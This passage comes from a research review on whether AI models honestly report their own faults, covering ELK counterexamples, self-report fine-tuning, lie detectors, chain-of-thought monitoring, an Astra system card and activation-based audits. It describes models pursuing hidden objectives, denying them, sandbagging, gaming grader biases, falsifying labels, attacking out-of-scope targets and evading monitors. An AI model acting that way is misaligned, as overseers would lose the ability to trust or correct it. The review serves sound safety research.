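- The evaluator makes a mistake in some circumstance outside training.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables.
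- Each question asks for the value of a variable, and the agent answers with its best guess.

Assuming shared variables makes the developers' job easier than it would be in practice, because nobody has to translate the AI's concepts into human ones. Even then, training may produce a simulator, so dropping the assumption would not help developers. Feedback on the agent's internals, or a training method with a known bias towards honesty, might help them a lot.

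If developers could read an agent's beliefs in its activations, they could reward answers that match them. Without that ability, they could still penalise suspicious ways of computing an answer. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter, the model that answers questions about what the predictor knows, for relying on the later stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show afterwards, so an honest reporter can use the earlier stages, while a reporter that simulates a human's judgement needs the predicted footage.

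They then found a case where this fails. A robber first makes the camera show a diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if he can do it undetected. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still undecided. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can now answer faster than an honest one, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

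Another proposal was to compare answers across situations. If two videos are nearly identical but tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks like a simulator. But a more careful simulator could keep its answers consistent by every standard people can check. Christiano and colleagues thought this objection was far from conclusive, because keeping simulated answers consistent might take more computation than answering honestly.

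A bad reporter might also hide what it is doing. One could try to detect a simulator by testing whether it helps predict what people will say, since it must contain a model of a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a scrambled simulator that would do badly on this test, and unscrambling it could be much harder than learning to predict people from scratch. These counterexamples show a penalty can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Christiano and colleagues think penalties at least narrow the set of situations in which training favors the simulator.

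Training methods also have biases that nobody designed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. If it is simpler for a model to say what is true than to say what a particular engineer would think, this bias favours honesty. Suppose a method adds an agent's errors on 10,000 questions to a penalty for complexity, and picks the agent with the lowest total. If the penalty is 20 for the honest agent and 50 for the simulator, the method picks the honest agent unless the engineer makes at least 30 predictable mistakes. But if the honest agent needs a complicated translation that raises its penalty to 60, the method picks the simulator even when the engineer makes no mistakes.

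Friedl and colleagues' result about learnable mistakes is consistent with this, because it concerns agents with the highest possible score, and a method that penalises complexity will sometimes select an agent with a slightly lower score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also cites experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes. The mistakes that persist tend to be systematic, such as sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is simple and well rewarded.

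The paper proposes telling a model during training how reliable its evaluator is, and telling it in use that the evaluator is excellent. In one test, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting the answer and *s* for accepting it, where *s* measured how suggestible the evaluator was and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values in that range are equally likely, both responses receive an average reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favor the honest response when the model isn't given *s*.

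Models trained without information about *s* accepted wrong answers in 47.9 percent of cases, almost the same as the 47.4 percent before training. Describing the evaluator's suggestibility during training, and then describing an evaluator with none, lowered the figure to 21.6 percent. However, only six of the nine runs responded strongly to the descriptions. The other three remained sycophantic, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. A model might also take the description of an ideal evaluator to mean something other than "say what is true", and developers would find that harder to notice on questions more difficult than one-digit addition.

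### Which self-reports the theorem covers

Friedl and colleagues' examples concern facts about the outside world, but *Y* could also be a fact about the agent, such as whether it copied a date from the previous record. If the overseer can't observe this fact, training on her feedback may produce an agent that says what she would believe about it. If she always checks the answer, her judgment always matches the truth, so even a simulator of her judgment gives true answers. In that case, the premise that she makes a mistake outside training is false.

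The table below sorts self-reports on this basis. The sorting is an inference from the theorem's premises, not a claim by Friedl and colleagues.

| Subject of the report | Can the overseer check it? | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Not until the system acts, and perhaps not then | Yes, if the plan already exists |
| Uncertainties | Rarely for a single guess, often for the average of many | Not as stated, but a similar argument covers questions that nobody ever settles |
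| Past errors | Sometimes, if other evidence survives | Yes, for errors that she can't confirm |
| Actions in a log that the system can't alter | Yes, if she reads and understands the log | No, for actions that she checks |

Developers can grade some reports of plans with hindsight. For example, if an agent says which server it will use, they can check ten minutes later whether it did. This training might produce an agent that reports its actual plans, or one that reports whatever plans the developers will eventually believe it had. Suppose an agent has to hand over a company's passwords in the spring and plans to keep one. Both kinds of agent would admit this if the manager would eventually notice, but if she would never find out, the second kind would promise to hand over everything.

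An agent can also make its report true by doing what it said it would do, which the manager would probably welcome. Friedl and colleagues' results about truthfulness and learnable mistakes don't cover this case, because they assume that the agent's answer affects only its score. The impossibility theorem holds without that assumption.

The theorem is hard to apply to reports of uncertainty because Friedl and colleagues consider only agents that assert a single value. They contrast ELK with scoring rules, like the one that penalized the X-ray system for misplaced confidence. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest when he is rewarded for it, but a solution to ELK has to produce an agent that is honest even when nobody will reward it. And if nobody can establish the true date of an invoice, the only outcome available for scoring may be the engineer's opinion, so the rule would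 reward the agent for predicting her opinion.

Reports of past errors may fall under the harsher result about learnable mistakes. People who grade the billing agent's summaries can't see the invented dates, so they expect a summary that reports no problems. Training with perfect feedback might still produce an honest agent, but if graders reward summaries for matching this expectation, they repeat a predictable mistake, and the agent with the highest score is one that doesn't report the invented dates.

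However, graders can let the agent's answer guide their checks, which the proof excludes. Suppose the engineer checks every confession and scores it 1 if it is true. She also checks one denial in ten, chosen at random, scores it 0 if it is false, and scores the rest 1. A false denial then earns 0.9 on average and a true confession earns 1, so the agent scores higher on average by confessing, even though she would catch only one false denial in ten. This works only for errors she can confirm once they are pointed out. It also fails if she deducts more than 0.1 for a confessed error.

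The result that capable agents are honest exactly when they are truthful may not extend to reports of errors, because it requires the agent's observations to determine the answer. An agent that can't observe the computation that produced a date is like a referee who relies on fallible linesmen, and becoming more capable won't necessarily make its account of that computation accurate. For recorded actions, the overseer can rely on the log instead of the agent's report.

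But the log helps only if somebody reads it. If the billing agent's log records every invented date but the graders read only the summary, the dates are latent for the graders and the theorem still applies. Even if they read the log, training doesn't guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues also prove a more general lemma, which covers any two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. An agent could therefore report its logged actions accurately throughout training and lie about them afterwards, for reasons unrelated to what an evaluator would believe, though the engineer could detect the lies by checking the log.

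## Experiments that train models to report their own faults

The impossibility theorem leaves open how often training on checkable questions produces a dishonest model. Researchers can measure this rate for faults they planted themselves. They train a model to admit one kind of fault, ask it about another kind, and check its answers against what they planted.

### Learning to admit wrong answers

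Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors and then asked it about secret goals. They wrote 770 short dialogues from 385 school-level questions, using a right and a wrong answer to each. In each dialogue, a user asks a question, such as what cell death from injury or disease is called, and the assistant answers either correctly ("necrosis") or wrongly ("apoptosis"). The user then asks whether that answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They call further training on these dialogues self-report fine-tuning. The model learned to make mistakes as well as admit them. On new questions, it gave false answers 39 percent of the time and correctly reported whether an answer was true 96 percent of the time.

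They then gave the model four tasks that each took 20 to 150 turns. In one, it organised a day trip to a national park while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it booked flights for a conference and chose American Airlines every time, although this was far more expensive. As a tutor, it tried to get a student's email address or send the student a suspicious link. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user writes anything, contained the hidden objective and an order to keep it confidential. For comparison, the model also did each task without a hidden objective.

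Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it had none. Li and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's admissions that are true, and recall is the share of cases with a hidden objective in which the model admits it. The score is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

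which is high only if both proportions are high. Each task produced 200 answers from runs with a hidden objective and 200 from runs without one. Suppose the model admits an objective in 194 of the first group and wrongly admits one in 2 of the second. Then its precision is 194/196, or 99 percent, its recall is 97 percent, and its F1 score is 0.98.

The trained model scored 0.98 on average across the four tasks. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model made false admissions in only 0 to 1 percent of the runs without a hidden objective, so it had not simply learned to confess to everything. A second copy of GPT-4.1, which read the transcripts and looked for suspicious behaviour, detected nothing on three of the four tasks. This shows that questioning a model can reveal things that monitoring misses, but not that questioning is generally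 better, because Li and colleagues had picked tasks that would be difficult for such a monitor.

The interrogator also tried to find out what the objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details. For the day trip, the details were that the model was sharing the user's location, which address it was using, and that the sharing would go on indefinitely. They counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten rounds of questioning. The trained model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. Starting with a multiple-choice question helped, because the model denied more when the questioning started with open questions. In a harder version, the prompt also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if questioned, which made no difference on three of the four tasks.

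Practice at admitting school-level mistakes can make a model reveal a hidden objective. The reason isn't obvious, but the effect seems to depend on training labels that agree with the model's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are right. One test used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 was always wrong and usually gave the same wrong answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the training dialogues described the correct answers as true, which contradicted what the model apparently believed. Much of it returned when the dialogues described the model's own wrong answers as true.

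This result doesn't show whether the model learned to say what it believes or what it expects its graders to believe, because a model that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one will expect its graders to accept that answer too. The result also suggests that the training might work less well on more capable models. On school-level questions, the trainers' labels agree with the model's beliefs because both know the answers. If the model knew better than its trainers, some of their labels would contradict its beliefs. But in the experiment the labels contradicted the model on every question, which is much worse than an occasional grading error.

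### What self-report fine-tuning leaves undone

In all four tasks, the hidden objective was a written instruction, so the model could confess by repeating it. The model reported the objective whether or not it had achieved it, and its success rate ranged from 45 to 100 percent. An overseer with access to the prompt could have read the objective there. But nobody told the billing agent to invent dates. If it learned to do so in training, it has no instruction to repeat. Li and colleagues warn that a model might pursue an objective it acquired this way without being able to describe it.

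Confessing also meant disobeying the order to keep the objective confidential, and the training had made the model less obedient in general. When its system prompt conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system prompt 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent before the training. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main reason for them. They would like future experiments to use situations where a model can be honest without disobeying an instruction.

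The trained model also pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before. When asked, it admitted that it was sending the user's location to a stranger, but it had still sent it. A system corrigible in the broad sense of Christiano's 2017 essay would have disclosed this without being asked, preferably before doing it. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to flag their own covert misbehaviour unprompted, and much less of it then went unnoticed.

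Still, an overseer who asks in time can correct a fault she would otherwise have missed. She doesn't have to give the work to a model that has practised making mistakes. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks, then questioned the trained copy as though it had done them. The copy detected hidden objectives nearly as well as before, but it revealed fewer details and held up less well against the cover stories.

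### Honesty training that may not use the answers

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried a wider range of lies. They put together five settings in which a model says things it apparently knows to be false. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't let any training method use them. A method could use general examples of honesty, but not examples from the setting where they would test it. This imitates the position of an overseer who can't check what the model tells her.

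| Setting | What the model does | Honesty reached |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | States a falsehood that suits its role, such as a campaign worker | Near or above 80% |
| Harmful requests | Gives a wrong answer when the user seems to intend harm | Near or above 80% |
| Encrypted instruction | Follows an instruction written in cipher and denies knowing about it | Near or above 80% |
| Password | Gets maths problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password | 58% of its performance with the password |
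| Hidden goal | Exploits the biases of automated graders and denies it | 36% with training, 10% with prompting |

The training examples showed a model confessing to harmful instructions in its prompt or to lies it had just told. In one, the prompt tells a car mechanic to play down safety faults, and the mechanic admits this when a customer asks. Training on such examples raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent, and adding prompts that called for honesty raised it to 65 percent. Three of the five models had learned their dishonesty through extra training, so any further training might have made them forget it. Wang and colleagues checked this by training the models on unrelated material such as computer code and web text, and the effect was clearly smaller.

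Wang and colleagues also showed the models transcripts of their own answers and asked whether these contained falsehoods. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The models scored 0.82 before honesty training and 0.88 after it. Even a model that has learned to lie about something can often recognise the lie in a transcript. This somewhat supports Christiano's hope that questioning a dishonest system in different ways will reveal inconsistencies. But Wang and colleagues made little effort to create a model that would lie consistently, so their results don't show how such a model would do.

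Wang and colleagues made the least progress in the hidden-goal setting, which is the one most like checking corrigibility. Its model came from an earlier study, in which researchers trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about 52 fictional biases in the automated graders that developers use in training. According to one document, the graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is out of place. The model learned to exploit these biases and to deny that it did. After honesty training, it sometimes confessed in detail and mentioned the chocolate. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well the model knows its own goal, so some of the remaining denials may be honest.

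An overseer who can check confessions may not need to train the model to confess. With a prompt that encouraged honesty, asking the original model the same question four times produced at least one honest answer about as often as asking the trained model once. But the overseer has to be able to tell which of the four answers is honest.

The more often a model confesses when there is something to confess, the more its denial should reassure the engineer. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that too many of the invoice dates are invented, and her agent wrongly confesses in 1 percent of the good cases. If it confesses in 36 percent of the bad cases, a denial lowers her estimate from 20 percent to about 14 percent. With the earlier stakes for the payment reminders (a gain of 10 or a loss of 100), she should still stop the agent from sending them. If it confesses in 65 percent of the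 bad cases, a denial lowers her estimate to about 8 percent, and letting the agent send them becomes slightly better than stopping it. She couldn't simply use these rates for her own agent, though, because Wang and colleagues measured them on quite different faults.

### Objectives and habits learned in training

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get models to describe habits that no prompt mentions. They trained several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. Then they trained one small add-on, called an adapter, so that any copy with it attached would describe its own habit. Finally, they attached the adapter to models with habits that had not appeared in its training.

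Fifty-six of these models came from AuditBench, a collection in which each model has one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With the adapter, one of the ten was right in 59 percent of investigations, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but an overseer who didn't know the answer would have to pick it out from among the wrong ones.

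Shenoy and colleagues also tested a Llama version of the model that exploits graders' biases. Asked 100 general questions, it admitted to 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores from the graders, the objective behind all of them. The billing agent might similarly admit to inventing dates without revealing that it would fill any gap that might cause a test to fail. The engineer could then stop it from inventing dates and still find invented phone numbers in the next migration.

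The adapter works less well on habits that a model had from the start. When the experimenters added two habits to a model after training the adapter, the model reported them in 22 and 26 percent of its answers. When they instead gave the habits to the original model, so that every copy used to train the adapter also had them, the rates fell to 8 and 10 percent. Direct questioning without the adapter still did worse, at 0 percent. But the 8 and 10 percent rates are probably the better guide to faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, because developers have no earlier copy without the fault.

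False alarms are a problem too. Two of the test models deliberately underperform during tests, and none of the ten methods tried in a previous study identified them reliably. With the adapter, these models reported this fault in 33 percent of their answers, but models without it also reported it in 15.8 percent of theirs. An overseer who initially thought a model had a 50 percent chance of having the fault should be only about 68 percent confident that it does after one such report.

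The original Llama 3.3 70B also confesses to things it hasn't done. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked it yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, training in concealment and cheating on evaluations, and it falsely confessed on 17 to 27 percent of them. Shenoy and colleagues could tell the adapter's real confessions from false ones by comparing them with the habits they had planted, but an overseer who didn't know the model's habits could not.

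Cooney and colleagues found that lies are much harder to detect when a model has learned them in training. They trained 13 models to deny something that, judging by their chains of thought, they believed. They then tested three detectors that rely on a model's activations or on the probabilities it gives to possible answers. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the detectors' typical accuracy was between 81 and 85 percent (guessing would give 50). On the models that had learned to lie in training, it was between 50 and 65 percent. One of the detectors still worked well when a prompt asked for the same behaviour, so the training made the lies harder for it to detect. These detectors don't rely on confessions, but the result is a reason not to assume success with objectives in a prompt will carry over to objectives learned in training.

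In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, trained the models on half of the types of lie, and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without the training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training, so the ability to recognise one's own lies may depend more on a model's general capability than on training for the task.

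Hopkins and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding that training models to admit school-level errors carries over almost perfectly to hidden objectives. The studies used different models, which may explain part of the difference. The difference may also arise because Li and colleagues' tasks stated every objective in the prompt, whereas some of the lies that Hopkins and colleagues collected had causes that the model may not have been able to detect. In one of their settings, a star beside a multiple-choice option led the model to choose it, but the model justified its choice by discussing the subject of the question and never mentioned the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's effect. They didn't test this, but if it is true, the model isn't concealing anything, and training it to be more candid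 won't make it mention the star.

### Whether an honest model knows why it acted

It is hard to tell from conversation whether a model has access to its own workings. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can describe thoughts fluently whether or not it has observed anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed a model's internal activity and checked whether its reports changed to match.

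He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern that represented dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought before it mentioned the word, and identified the thought correctly. A model that mentioned the word first could have inferred the injection from its own writing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has similarly strict rules, under which a model fails if it denies detecting anything but then mentions the word.

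Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the strength and place in the network that worked best. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one, although 100 trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. An injected pattern might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no, and it did not say yes more often.

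The model did much worse when it wasn't told about the injections. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of its 50 answers suggested introspection. Overseers will usually have to ask open questions like this one, since they don't know in advance which internal event to ask about. Even the successful answers contained details that Lindsey couldn't verify, such as a claim that a thought felt overly intense, and the model may have made these up.

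In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model whether it had meant to write a word, which is closer to what an overseer would ask after an error. He inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, the model said the word was intentional. This suggests the model was checking its earlier activations and not just judging whether the word fitted. However, it had not chosen the word in either case, so its second answer was wrong even if it was sincere.

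A model may also have information about itself that it doesn't report by default. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and it reported only 0.3 percent of the injections. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied noticing anything, its internal activity contained clear signs of the injection, which faded in the last layers of the network. Its answers about which of nine concepts it had received carried 1.05 bits of information, about a third of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts with certainty.

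So a denial may mean only that the overseer asked in the wrong way. But even a model that reliably noticed injected concepts might be unable to explain its actions. Noticing that something about dust is present is much simpler than working out which computation put a particular date in a particular field, and Lindsey notes that models can describe inaccurately how they do calculations.

### When a model recognises the test

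Developers can also train a model not to misbehave in secret, which would leave it with less to confess. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tried this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written principles against covert action and trained the models to reason about these principles before acting. In 26 tests unlike those in the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent.

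But the models often noted in their chains of thought that they were probably in a test. The experimenters found that this belief made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common, so they couldn't rule out that test awareness accounted for part of the improvement. Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests and never acts covertly in those. If it acts covertly in 0.4 percent of all tests, it does so in 4 percent of the tests it mistakes for real work, and perhaps equally often in real work.

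Experiments on confession have the same weakness, and it may be worse there because, outside of tests, people rarely ask a model whether it has a secret objective.

### Why every experiment needs known answers

These studies give fairly good reason to ask current models about their own faults, since a confession gives an overseer something specific to check. A small amount of training can make a model reveal secret instructions it would otherwise deny having and, much less reliably, some habits it learned in earlier training.

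The studies can't show that a model stays honest when nobody can check its answers, because somebody has to know the right answers to score an experiment. Li and colleagues wrote the hidden objectives, and Shenoy and colleagues planted the habits. Wang and colleagues withheld the answers from their training methods but used them to score the results. In all of these experiments, an evaluation simulator that simulated a well-informed evaluator would therefore score the same as an honest model.

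Wang and colleagues' encrypted instruction counts against one kind of evaluation simulator, a model that reports only what a reader who can't decode the cipher would believe. The trained model usually revealed the instruction, which such a simulator could not have done. But the cipher only shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so a model that simulated a slightly cleverer reader would have revealed the instruction too.

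Experimenters also have to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, since otherwise it may just be mistaken. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing this is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test their methods only on lies that someone can detect in another way, which are likely to be easier to detect. Even for these lies, the labels are uncertain. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels when they used a stronger model to review which answers were lies.

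A partial remedy would be to question the agent about invoices whose paper copies are still in a warehouse, then fetch the copies a month later to check its answers. Like other grading with hindsight, this can't expose an agent that admits only what people will eventually find out.

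## Experiments that find and repair faults without trusting the model's account

An overseer can look for faults without asking the model anything, by reading the reasoning it writes while it works, watching what it does, and examining its activations. These methods miss a great deal, but that may not matter much for some faults that recur. Suppose the billing agent invents dates in a hundred migrations, and a monitor has an independent 5 percent chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 percent. After one flag, the engineer knows what to look for, so she can check the other migrations and have the developers retrain the agent.

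This is much easier to achieve than honest answers to every question. It depends on the fault recurring, each occurrence doing limited damage, and developers being able to repair the fault once they know about it. It also assumes that the monitor's misses are partly due to chance, because a monitor that can't detect invented dates will miss them all hundred times.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

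In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how often a model's chain of thought mentions something that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases where a hint had changed the answer, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

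Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and training method and model family predicted it better than size did. The rates are somewhat uncertain because it isn't always clear what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

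A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. The engineer who reads only the billing agent's summary could therefore miss much of what the agent wrote in its reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This seems right, because a hint that a professor favours option C might lead a model to reconsider C and find a good argument for it, and that written argument would then be a real cause of its answer. But an overseer looking for faults needs to know about the causes the model left out. The billing agent could accurately describe how it converted 59,600 invoices and omit the other 400.

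A chain of thought isn't independent evidence either, because the model under suspicion wrote both it and the summary. If neither mentions invented dates, the model may still have invented some. The reasoning is still better evidence than the summary when the model needs it to do the task. On a hard enough problem, a model has to write down intermediate results to use them later, even if a reader would object to them. This advantage shrinks as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

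### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes escaped detection when OpenAI instructed it to try. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

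OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the measurements in more detail. Astra performed a task, and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. Depending on the test, the question was whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI scored the monitor based on the share of positive cases it caught and the share of negative cases it correctly cleared. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80 percent of positive cases and clears 90 percent of negative ones scores 0.72.

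When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of this gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, which left out or weakened the evidence. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains, but Astra remained harder to monitor in two of the test settings. In these, the experimenters made a change to the task that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't depend on the change.

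When the monitor saw only actions and outputs, it did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In two settings the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored better only because it concealed a violation less skilfully. When the monitor saw both reasoning and actions, it generally did worse on Astra, so Astra's more revealing actions did not make up for its less revealing reasoning.

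OpenAI expects that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. Subtler faults are harder to recognise, because an honest mistake can look exactly like a deliberate one. If Astra did badly on a piece of safety research, its actions might not show whether it had tried. A monitor that sees only the billing agent's actions could easily notice a deleted database, but an invented date looks like any other entry.

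Poorer monitoring also makes a lower count of flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. As an invented example, suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 percent, giving 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80 percent, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40 percent. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, but the flag count alone is consistent with both explanations. OpenAI also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

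### Audits with and without an answer key

Auditors try to find faults that routine monitoring misses. In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced auditing games, in which organisers plant an objective in a model and auditors have to find it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes these games as tests of whether a tool can uncover what a model has learned but won't reveal when asked. Marks and colleagues used the model that adds chocolate to recipes to please automated graders, and compared different levels of access. Black-box auditors can only send a model messages and study its replies, while white-box auditors can also examine its internals.

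The organisers of such a game know whether the auditors have succeeded, but a company that audits its own billing agent doesn't know whether there is anything to find. It therefore can't tell whether its search was thorough or stopped too soon.

Apollo Research, an outside auditor, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections, so an auditor who relied on its answers could have been misled. A small audit would probably have missed the problem, because at a rate of 17 in 10,000, a hundred runs have about an 84 percent chance of containing no falsified labels.

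Apollo did not treat the low rates it observed as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The testing was brief, and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6 percent at the highest.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a fault by watching Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled it out, this fell to 2 of 500. The institute didn't need Astra's own account to find the fault or to learn that clearer instructions made it much rarer. It is less clear what Astra would do outside a simulation, because it often considered that the environment might not be real.

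### Probes and activation explainers

Auditors with white-box access can look for information in a model's activations that its words leave out. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and find a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. For a list of activations **h**, the probe computes

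*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*)),

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are two, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The sum is 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of about 0.82 that the statement is true.

A probe answers only the question its trainers labelled. An activation explainer answers questions in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues run the model under investigation on some text and record its activations. They then insert these into a second copy of the model, which they have trained to interpret them, and ask it something like "What is this person's favourite food?" At each place where they insert a recorded activation **v**, they add it to the activation **h** that is already there:

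**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖.

This gives the addition the same magnitude as the existing activation, so the explainer can read activations of very different sizes.

They trained the explainer on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words before or after the recorded activations. All the activations came from the original model, but the explainer could partly interpret copies that had undergone further training:

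| What the explainer had to recover | Explainer's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An encoded instruction the model was secretly following | 59% | 52% for the best earlier white-box method |
| A word the model would hint at but not say | 21% | 4% for the best earlier white-box method |
| Facts about fictional people, in open models | About 14% | About 5% for a copy without explainer training |
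| Facts about fictional people, in Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | No clear gain from more varied training |

On a similar set of fictional people, other researchers found that linear probes were right 25 percent of the time, while the open models gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly. Asking a willing model can therefore work much better than reading its activations. White-box access didn't always help with unwilling models either. The explainer matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

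The explainer's answers are also often guesses, and nothing marks which ones are uncertain. If an answer said that the engineer's agent had copied an invoice date from the previous record, she couldn't tell from the answer whether it was based on evidence or just plausible. The secrets that Karvonen and colleagues planted were narrow and simple, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many more ways.

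### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Another way to read activations is to work out which words they make a model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations affected the model's output, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. These averages can then be applied to a new activation to give a ranked list of words it tends to make the model say, even if the model never says them in this case.

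The researchers tested these readings by changing the activations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, the model said "rugby". Across 14 categories, such replacements put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 percent of the time.

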